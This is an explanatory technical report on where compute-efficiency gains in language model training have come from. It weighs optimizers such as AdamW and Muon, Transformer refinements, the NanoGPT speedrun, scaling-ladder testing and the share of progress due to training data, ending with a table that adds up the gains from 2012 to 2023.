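Balance also affects how small the experts should be. Tian and colleagues found that the loss rose again when experts became too small, and that larger experts worked better when balance was poor. One of Krajewski's small models trained fastest in real time at a granularity of 8, because at 16 the router's added work outweighed the benefit of smaller experts.

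### Multipliers from developers in 2026

Some developers now publish efficiency gains for their own models. Reflection AI tested proposed changes to Beam on a series of smaller models and calculated each change's compute-equivalent gain. It treated differences of less than 5% as too small to distinguish from random variation. Because Reflection AI was refining a mixture-of-experts model, these tests measure improvements to its recipe, not how much compute the mixture-of-experts design saves over a dense model.

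The Chinese company Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) that its Kimi K3 model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. The announcement attributes this jointly to greater sparsity, better training and data recipes, and two changes in how information flows through the network.

Sparsity changed little between K2 and K3. K2 has about 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones (Kimi, 2025), while Kimi lists 2.8 trillion and 104 billion for K3. The share of experts that the router selects fell from 2.1% (8 of 384) to 1.8% (16 of 896), but the share of all parameters that are active rose from about 3.1% to 3.7%. Under Tian's formula, the change in the share of experts yields a gain of less than 10%. K3 also uses a new kind of expert layer that the formula does not cover, so the layer's contribution to the 2.5-fold gain remains unknown.

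## Optimizers and smaller changes to the training recipe

Besides redesigning the network, developers have made many smaller changes to how they train it, including replacing the optimizer, rearranging the calculations inside each layer and adjusting dozens of settings. In careful tests, most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than half. Larger claimed savings, especially from new optimizers, have often shrunk once researchers tuned the older method as thoroughly as the new one.

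### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the backward pass calculates a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. This takes little arithmetic, so a better optimizer saves compute mainly by reaching the same loss in fewer steps, and therefore with fewer tokens.

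The simplest method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It changes each parameter w by the rule

w ← w − η × g

where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. Each batch is only a sample of the text, so the gradient is a noisy estimate. Most versions of SGD therefore use momentum, which replaces g with a running total of recent gradients in which the random errors partly cancel.

SGD has one learning rate for every parameter, so a parameter with a gradient of 1 moves 1,000 times as far as one with a gradient of 0.001. A learning rate high enough for the second parameter may make the first overshoot.

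Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2014, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Most language models since then have used Adam or its close relative AdamW, whose rule is

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When a gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 whatever the gradient's size, so the two parameters in the example move about equally far. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large.

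### SGD and AdamW at different batch sizes

In ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, a small Transformer needed 1.67 times as much compute with SGD as with AdamW. Adam and AdamW performed about equally well. The researchers also trained a family of Transformers with SGD and found nearly the same slope as with AdamW, which suggests that the gain does not depend on scale, at least among very small models. But the SGD runs were unstable, and the researchers found it almost impossible to scale up the models with batches of more than 128 sequences.

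Batch size turns out to matter a great deal. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using three batch sizes and tuning the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. Every run used the same amount of compute:

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per batch | Perplexity with Adam | Perplexity with SGD |
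|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33,000 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| 256 | 131,000 | 28.2 | 33.1 |
| 1,024 | 524,000 | 29.4 | 65.9 |

Adam did about equally well at every batch size, while SGD got much worse as the batches grew. These gaps can be converted to compute using the irreducible loss and exponent that Gundlach and colleagues used for their Transformers. At the smallest batch size, SGD would need about 1.6 times as much compute to match Adam, which is close to their own measurement. At 256 sequences, it would need about 3 times as much. These conversions are rough because the two studies used different text, and the gap at 1,024 sequences is too large to convert sensibly.

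Srećković and colleagues trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters for longer and on even smaller batches, of about 16,000 tokens. SGD reached a lower loss than Adam at both sizes.

The researchers attribute the pattern to noise in the gradient, which a larger batch reduces. The noise doesn't change SGD's average movement per step, so early in training a larger batch adds compute to each step without moving the parameters much further. Adam behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. When the gradient is noisy, the sign is often wrong, and the wrong moves cancel many of the right ones. In their analysis, a sign-based method's progress per step grows with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large gives twice the progress, until nearly all the signs are right.

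A further experiment supports the idea that SGD does poorly with large batches because of the direction of its steps. Steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length trained the model almost as well as Adam did, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length did about as badly as SGD.

Developers of large models cannot simply use small batches, because they have to divide each batch among thousands of chips. During warmup, Reflection AI's Beam trained on 178.5 billion tokens in 3,547 steps, or about 50 million tokens per batch, some 1,500 times the smallest batch in the table. The 1.67-fold gain therefore applies to a setting where SGD still works well. In a large training run, Adam helps mainly by making big batches, and so large clusters, usable.

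### How Muon works

AdamW adjusts each number in a weight matrix separately, while Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole. Any change to a matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In an ordinary update, a few directions are often much stronger than the rest. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, which lets the network also learn along the weak ones.

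An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation. It scales the momentum matrix X so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies the following formula five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each pass leaves the directions unchanged but turns a singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Two directions with strengths of 0.9 and 0.01, a 90-fold difference, end up with strengths of about 0.68 and 0.70.

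Muon works only on matrices inside the network, so developers still use AdamW for the embeddings, the last layer and the normalization settings. Muon uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each parameter instead of two. It requires little extra arithmetic. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that an optimizer takes about 1% to 3% as long as the forward and backward passes.

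Liu and colleagues, most of them at Moonshot, also found that Muon's original version lost its advantage as models and datasets grew. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, Muon at first reduced the loss faster than AdamW, but some weights later became too large. Adding weight decay solved the problem. The researchers also rescaled the updates, because Muon otherwise makes smaller changes to large matrices than to small ones. When a gain shrinks with scale, the cause can therefore be a fault in the recipe that a small correction may fix.

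### Muon against a well-tuned AdamW

With these corrections, Liu and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW on dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% as much compute.

The paper's fitted formulas for the loss are 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW. Muon's exponent is slightly smaller, which implies that its gain over AdamW shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. The published exponents are rounded, so the figure could be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

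The same team trained a mixture-of-experts model with each optimizer on 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored higher on the coding test HumanEval (37.2 compared with 29.3) and on the mathematics test MATH (19.8 compared with 16.1). The two were nearly equal on MMLU, and the AdamW version did better on BBH. But these scores come from the middle of a planned run, before the learning rate had fallen to its final level.

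In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn against comparisons of this kind because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls. They tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that noticeably lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data amount, then focused on the settings whose best values changed with scale.

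To express the results as savings, the researchers fitted a curve at each model size for how AdamW's loss changed with the amount of training data. They then calculated how much data AdamW would need to match the loss of each of the other optimizers. Because the model size is the same, the ratio of AdamW's data to the other optimizer's data is also the ratio of their compute, apart from the optimizers' own computation.

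No alternative to AdamW achieved more than a 1.4-fold gain, although many earlier papers had reported twofold gains. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to poor tuning of AdamW in those papers. Several of them used the training recipe of GPT-3, whose learning rate peaks at 0.0006. That is far too low for a model with about 100 million parameters, and correcting this one setting made AdamW nearly twice as efficient. An optimizer with no real advantage could therefore appear to save nearly half the compute when compared with the uncorrected version.

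Less obvious settings matter too. Wen and colleagues lowered AdamW's loss on one small model from 3.298 to 3.263 by doubling the warmup and halving the batch size. By the same rough conversion as above, that improvement is equivalent to using about 1.3 times the compute, which is as much as many of the new optimizers gain.

Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make a test fair, either. Lion, an optimizer designed to use less memory, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Even a tuned baseline can mislead if the experiment has another flaw. The original experiments with Sophia, another optimizer, used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but the code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. Wen and colleagues found no significant gain from Sophia for models with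 fewer than 500 million parameters.

Muon and other optimizers that treat each matrix as a whole still did better than AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models grew, from up to 1.4-fold at 130 million parameters to roughly 1.3-fold at 300 to 520 million and 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, average benchmark scores were 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

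That prediction is uncertain. For the largest models, Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller ones, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. A 1.1-fold gain corresponds to only about a 1% difference in reducible loss, so a small error in Muon's settings could hide much of its advantage. The gain also increased with the amount of data at a fixed model size, and developers now use far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. But a related optimizer called Soap did better than Muon at high ratios of data to parameters.

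Estimates of the gain vary across other studies. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute, with slightly larger savings in larger models. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it saved only 10% to 15% of the training tokens, a gain of 1.1-fold to 1.2-fold. *AdaMuon* (2025) introduces a variant of Muon. The variant's largest advantage over AdamW appeared in a test where AdamW's learning rate made training unstable, which again suggests that the measured gain depends on the baseline. On a more stable 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variant took 31% less time than Adam to reach the same loss, but only 3% less than Muon.

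Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* reports that Muon's advantage stays constant or grows as batches get larger. Liu and colleagues used batches of roughly 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues found about half a million best for a small AdamW model. Another 2025 benchmark, which Wen and colleagues discuss, used batches of at most 100,000 tokens in its most thorough tests, where two improved versions of AdamW beat Muon. If this pattern continues, small experiments could understate Muon's advantage in a run with tens of millions of tokens per batch.

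Several developers have adopted Muon for large models. Moonshot used a version of it for Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Reflection AI instead trained Beam with AdamC, a variant of AdamW. Adoption suggests that Muon works at scale, but it doesn't show how much Muon saves, and some developers may value its lower memory use. The best-controlled tests support a 1.1- to 1.4-fold gain in small dense models. Nobody has published an equally careful comparison at the scale of current models.

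### Changes inside the Transformer

Developers have also revised several parts of the original Transformer. The changes are simple enough to test one at a time.

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range as they pass through many layers. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number, then divides by the list's standard deviation. RMSNorm is simpler. It skips the subtraction and divides each number by the square root of the average of the squared numbers. The 2017 Transformer normalized the numbers after adding each layer's output to the running total. Later models usually normalize the input to each layer instead, which leaves the running total untouched and makes training more stable.

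Position encoding gives the network each token's position, since attention alone does not account for word order. The original method adds a pattern of sine waves to each token's embedding. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are rather than on their absolute positions.

Activation functions are the nonlinear steps in the feed-forward layers. GeLU, a common choice, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. SwiGLU calculates two sets of numbers from the same input and uses one, the gate, to scale the other.

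The learning-rate schedule determines how the learning rate rises during warmup and falls afterwards. The original Transformer's schedule lowered it in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of steps. Many later recipes lower it along half a cosine wave, so it falls slowly at first, then faster, and levels off near the end.

Gundlach and colleagues measured what each change contributed in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

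| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sine-wave position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization, both before each layer | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

These gains overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. They also come from models trained with less than 2 × 10^15 FLOP and compared at a high loss. The researchers expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on text length, which was only 128 tokens here. Earlier work estimated that gain at 1.1- to 1.3-fold. The nearly equal slopes of the 2017-style and modern Transformers suggest that these changes do not become much more valuable with scale, although the researchers varied the size only with all the changes reverted together.

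Sanderson and colleagues, in their 2025 study of which innovations depend on scale, ran similar tests on a larger model, a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They chose methods that had stayed in use through several generations of models, assuming that these were more likely to be real improvements. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave about a 3.5-fold gain, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account by one of the team. The study estimated a 1.7-fold gain for rotary encoding alone.

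The combined 3.5-fold gain is hard to compare with the table. FlashAttention does not reduce the number of operations, so it can contribute to that gain only if the measure of compute reflects time as well as FLOPs. The team also tested multi-query attention, in which several parallel attention calculations share one set of keys and values. It saved no training compute in the small model, though it greatly reduces the memory needed to run a large one.

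Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that leading AI companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes one worth about 2 times, and occasionally one worth about 10 times. Both sets of tests are consistent with this description.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, provides an unusually complete history of such improvements. In the main track, participants try to train a model with at most about 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point is Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 model. A second track starts from a model with 350 million parameters. Every record comes with its code, training curve and time, so anyone can see which change produced which gain.

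*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the FLOPs of each record and to sort the records by their main innovation. Changes to the network's design contributed most. Most records improved only modestly on the previous one, but together they reduced the compute needed roughly 30-fold. Almost all the reduction in training time came from using fewer FLOPs. Other improvements, such as faster software, sped up training only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest.

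Gundlach calculates progress of 1.6-fold a year by spreading the total gain over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. This assumes that the contest is a good stand-in for progress since GPT-2. The contest produced the gain in about two years, which would be more than fivefold a year. But participants could use ideas that other researchers had published since 2019, so that rate partly measures how quickly they collected existing improvements, and neither figure measures how fast new ideas appear.

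The speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year is close to the 1.58-fold that Gundlach derives from the 2025 paper's results for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. He calls the agreement suspiciously close, because the two estimates cover different periods and different innovations. The paper's estimate includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which came before the speedrun's starting point. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the paper's experiments account for only a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun improvements would not work in larger models and that the paper missed some real innovations.

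The contest's main weakness is that participants can overfit to one task, adjusting every setting for one model size, one dataset and one target loss. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest and helped to develop Muon, has said that some of the winning changes are unlikely to scale. Even so, when someone applied the improvements to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller. That is good evidence that much of the progress carries over to models about ten times larger than the contest's, but little evidence about models a thousand times larger.

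The rules also keep the training data fixed, so the record doesn't include gains from better text. As the runs get shorter, starting the software and loading the data take up a larger share of each recorded time. Gundlach therefore recommends tracking FLOPs and tokens as well as time.

### Testing changes on a ladder of model sizes

Developers of large models need to know whether a small gain will hold at full scale before they pay for the final run. Reflection AI tested changes to Beam on a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. In any one test, all the models had the same ratio of training tokens to active parameters and the same ratio of width to depth.

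The developers fitted a scaling law to the current recipe, retrained the models with the proposed change, and calculated the change's compute-equivalent gain at each model size. They accepted the change if the gain held reliably across sizes and the change didn't make training less stable or benchmark scores worse.

Developers can use this procedure to reject an idea that looks good in a single small test. If a new method's gains fell from 1.4 to 1.3 to 1.1 as model size increased, as Muon's did in tests by Wen and colleagues, a developer would have reason to doubt that it would help in the final model. Reflection AI found that models with fewer than 500 million active parameters gave little useful information. Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a model less than a hundredth of that size.

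Optimizer settings must also change with scale, or larger models will be poorly tuned. Reflection AI fitted a formula in which the best learning rate is proportional to the square root of the batch size and to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.32. Under this formula, quadrupling the batch size doubles the best learning rate, and training on ten times as many tokens roughly halves it.

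Beam's final run went through its code dataset 2.3 times on average, but a small test model needs so few tokens that it would never train on the same text twice. A change that works only on fresh text could pass the test and fail in the final run. Reflection AI therefore reduced the data available for each test in proportion to the length of the run, so that small models repeated each source about as often as Beam would.

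Occasionally the developers trained the next-largest model with many accepted changes at once. This revealed interactions that had not appeared in separate tests, and the combined recipe became the new baseline.

The largest test model had about a quarter of Beam's active parameters. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, Beam needs about 15 times as much compute, so the developers still had to extrapolate, but far less than in the LSTM comparison. Beam's loss matched the prediction, which supports the recipe as a whole. It doesn't confirm the gain from each change, because the developers did not retrain the full-size model without them.

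Researchers outside large companies have also begun to test changes at several model sizes. In November 2026, Xiong, Chen and colleagues proposed a design called Attention Latent Feedback. It lets the early layers that process a token use what the later layers calculated for the previous token, which they cannot do in a normal Transformer. The design lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 in mixture-of-experts models of three sizes, with up to 4 billion parameters.

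At 1.6 billion parameters, the new design matched an ordinary model trained on 1.38 times as many tokens. The saving in compute is smaller, because Xiong and colleagues process the text twice in the last quarter of training. If each pass takes about as much compute as a normal one, the whole run takes 1.25 times the compute of an ordinary run on the same number of tokens, so the gain in compute efficiency is only about 1.1-fold.

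### Changes that make large runs possible

Some of the most widely used changes, such as FlashAttention, save almost no arithmetic. A simple program compares every token in a text with every other by building a table of match scores and storing it in the chip's main memory. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, the length used in Beam's first stage of training, that table has about 268 million entries. A layer with 48 parallel attention calculations, as in Beam, would need 48 such tables, or about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks inside the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table. It produces the same result with far less memory and much less time spent moving data.

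Such improvements may look unimportant on small models. The speedrun's starting point already included FlashAttention and other fast software, which may explain why later improvements of this kind contributed so little. To estimate the earlier gains, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that Karpathy spent on a replication in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10, and the replication used about a third of the FLOPs. That leaves a factor of slightly more than 2 for better use of the chips. The estimate is very uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes over the data were used to train GPT-2.

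Even an accurate cost ratio would leave out much of the benefit. A model that does not fit in memory cannot be trained on the same chips, however long the run. Methods for dividing one model among many chips solve this without changing the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some of the changes in their ablations matter more for reliability than for efficiency. RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules saved little compute in their tests but make training more stable.

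Stability becomes more important as networks get deeper. Each attention or feed-forward layer adds its output to a running total. If the outputs are independent and equally large, the total grows with the square root of their number. Beam has 104 such layers, so its total would grow to about 10 times the size of a single output. Reflection AI divides the running total after n layers by the square root of n, which keeps its size roughly constant. The change adds almost no computation. It may not lower the loss of a small model, but in a large one it reduces the risk that the numbers will grow out of control and ruin a training run that has occupied thousands of chips for weeks.

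Other savings depend on changes like these. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so developers could get its largest gains only after they had made very large training runs practical.

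## The share that belongs to training data

Developers have also changed the text that models learn from. A model trained on better text may need less compute to reach the same ability, and trend studies count that saving as algorithmic progress. Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the recent progress came from better data. He pointed to Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 although the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup. In his Epoch AI review, Anson Ho found the argument plausible, partly because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But he noted that studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic (machine-written) text still find very fast progress.

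Beren said he had no detailed evidence. He proposed an experiment that would use the same compute to train models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters more. Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

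They trained combinations of these recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every run used the same tokenizer, batch size and context length. At each budget they varied the model size to find the best balance between parameters and data, and tuned the peak learning rate. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, and converted the scores into compute-equivalent gains.

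At 10^19 FLOP, changes in datasets from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, or about 1.51-fold per year. Changes in model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or about 1.24-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a simple formula in which each recipe and each dataset adds a fixed number of points to the score. The formula explained 88% of the variation, so a better dataset raised the score by roughly the same amount whichever recipe they used. The other 12% includes interactions and noise, which they could not separate well because they trained each combination only once.

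Effects that add up in points do not necessarily multiply in compute. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han found that the 2025 recipe and dataset together improved on those of 2019 by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the 12-fold data gain holds for the 2019 recipe, then switching to the 2025 recipe afterwards adds only about 1.25-fold. How much credit models get then depends on whether the new recipe is added before or after the new data, as in a Shapley analysis.

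The experiment also leaves out the largest gains from model design. It starts with GPT-2, after the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and balances model size and data well in every combination, which removes any gain from Chinchilla scaling. Patel and Han do not include mixture-of-experts in their list of recipe changes. They also did not test synthetic or expert-written text, and most of their datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their result is good evidence about public recipes and web datasets since 2019, but not about the whole period from 2012.

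### Why loss cannot settle the question

A model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so the choice of test text can determine which of two datasets appears better.

Testing each model on unseen text from its own dataset doesn't show which dataset is better, because some text is easier to predict. A dataset full of repeated legal notices would give a very low loss and a nearly useless model. Gundlach and colleagues describe perplexity as "dataset-relative" and ran no experiments on data.

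Benchmarks can favour training data that resembles their questions. In the experiment by Patel and Han, training on a dataset called the Pile gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates. Patel and Han suggest that much of this material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might well have ranked the two datasets differently.

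Beren thinks this resemblance is the main reason newer data work better. By "high quality" he means text that matches the tasks developers care about or, more cynically, the tests they use. He compares Qwen3 to a child prepared for one exam since birth, and suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better.

Research on filtering supports part of this. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports higher benchmark scores from selecting training documents that are similar to the benchmarks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studies a popular method in which a classifier learns to recognise a small set of high-quality documents, then picks similar ones from the web. The method improved benchmark scores but did not necessarily make the model better at predicting the high-quality set.

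Better training data can therefore improve benchmark scores a lot while reducing loss only a little. Ho and colleagues derived the 22,000-fold saving from losses on Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, so the 12-fold benchmark gain should not be counted as one of its factors.

### Better data or better use of it

Gundlach draws a different lesson from Andrej Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. By Karpathy's account, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 model on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. His replication matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. That is a 3- to 4-fold reduction in tokens. For the smallest GPT-2, the reduction was about 10-fold, assuming OpenAI also trained it on 100 billion tokens.

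But the replications differ from the originals in more than text quality. OpenAI probably went through its dataset ten times or more, while the replications generally used each document once. The amounts of data also differed. If the smallest GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, that was about 800 per parameter, far more than the 20 given by the Chinchilla rule.

Gundlach sums up his view as "it is not the data, but how you use it". OpenAI could have saved much of this compute without finding better text, by using a bigger dataset, repeating it fewer times and choosing better how long to train. He estimates that better data quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, reduced the compute needed 2- to 4-fold over the period, while quality and use together reduced it 10-fold or more at some scales. These figures are rough, because published estimates of the number of passes range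 from 12 to 100. He is more willing to credit data for progress on specialised tests, such as those of advanced mathematics.

Repeating training data can also be useful. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that up to ten passes through a heavily filtered dataset can work better than one pass through a dataset ten times larger, if developers adjust the training recipe. Ten passes through GPT-2's less carefully filtered text may have been less worthwhile.

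Gundlach's explanation also does not account for the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which is less than one pass through OpenWebText, the smallest dataset. The gain must come mainly from the text itself, including any resemblance to the benchmarks.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives another rough division of the credit, based on Karpathy's later nanochat project. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, compared with $43,000 for the original, a roughly 600-fold reduction. The post suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, faster software for 2.5, better learning algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and data accounts for 56% of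 that reduction on a logarithmic scale. These four factors are guesses made to check that the explanation is plausible, so they add little independent support to the measured result.

### Filtering in small and large models

Patel and Han used less than a thousandth of the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for their largest runs, and they suspect that better data matter less for larger models. Junk in the training text takes up capacity that a small model needs for something else, but a large model may have enough capacity to learn from good and bad text alike.

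Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the text as needed, and measured the average loss on three other collections of text.

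The unfiltered sample went from the worst choice at small compute budgets to the best at the largest. Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on it than on four of the five filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on it than on any of the five.

Mohri and colleagues added extra web documents, with their words shuffled, to the training data. These made the 15-million-parameter model worse, but most of the mixtures eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model. Shuffled text still contains related words close together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France.

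The researchers suggest that a large model can process bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the parts it uses for good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks with unrelated inputs. The bad tasks do no harm if the model has enough capacity for all the tasks, but otherwise the tasks compete for capacity and the model's error rises.

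However, filtering also reduces the amount of text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. The unfiltered sample may have given better results partly because it contained more text, so the experiment does not show that quality doesn't matter for large models when good text is plentiful.

The advantage of filtering also lasts longer when there is more text to choose from. For a 1-billion-parameter model and a sample of 670 million tokens, training on the unfiltered text overtook training on text selected by a standard filter, RefinedWeb, after about one pass. This took three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. From these results, Mohri and colleagues project that filtering a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would stop helping at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.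 If the projection is right, filtering still saves compute at 2023 budgets, though perhaps less than in small experiments.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used each document only once, so its results do not depend on repeated text. It found that the best filter became looser as compute grew. Keeping the best 3% of documents worked best below 10^21 FLOP, 10% around 10^22 and 30% beyond 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found no clear trend in similar experiments after allowing for noise, and suggests that the other result relies on extrapolation. Even if the best filter does become looser, filtering could still save nearly as much, and neither paper's result on the best filter shows how much filtering saves at each budget.

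Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets, at training budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, that comes closer to measuring the contribution of data. Most of the older datasets differed by no more than 3-fold in training efficiency, but for one new dataset, DCLM-Baseline, its creators claimed a 10-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues put this contribution at no more than 3-fold and left it out of their total because it was so uncertain. If the 10-fold claim is correct, much of the benefit of better data remained at those budgets.

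The share due to data could still fall as budgets grow, because the share due to model changes probably rises. Patel and Han acknowledge that some of the recipe changes they tested may help only in larger models or with longer contexts. Two thirds is therefore more likely too high than too low as an estimate of what filtering and selecting web text contributed to large training runs since 2019. The estimate does not cover synthetic or expert-written data, which may have contributed much more.

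### Data and the unexplained remainder

Gundlach and colleagues could not explain a factor of 6.5 in the 22,000-fold saving. In an online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, a co-author wrote that it does not claim that data must account for the remainder, and certainly not that data explain the broader improvement in models' abilities. The calculation uses loss, and nobody understands well how loss relates to performance on particular tasks. The co-author thought that many specific changes led to many specific differences in ability, which are hard to add up in the same units.

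This reply also means that data may have contributed more than the gap. Text that makes a model much better at mathematics may hardly change its loss on Wikipedia, so its benefit would be missing from both the 22,000-fold total and the gap. Data selection is also only one possible explanation for the gap. Others are better tokenizers, small innovations that nobody tested, and errors in the slopes fitted to LSTMs and Transformers.

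## Adding the contributions together

Gundlach and colleagues first tried to explain the 22,000-fold saving with their own measurements on very small models and results from earlier papers. Each source accounted for less than 10-fold, so together they explained less than 100-fold. The total became much larger only when they extrapolated the fitted slopes of LSTMs and Transformers to 2023 compute budgets. The current version of their paper gives about 3,360-fold for 2012 to 2023, most of it from the Transformer.

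### The account for 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues start from an LSTM and replace it with a 2017-style Transformer, using the Kaplan rule to set model size and the amount of data. They then switch to the Chinchilla rule. Finally, they add the later refinements to the Transformer, which together gave a 1.33-fold gain, and mixture-of-experts, for which they assumed a 2-fold gain.

| Step | Compute-equivalent gain | Halvings of compute | Log share |
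|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style Transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| All three | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

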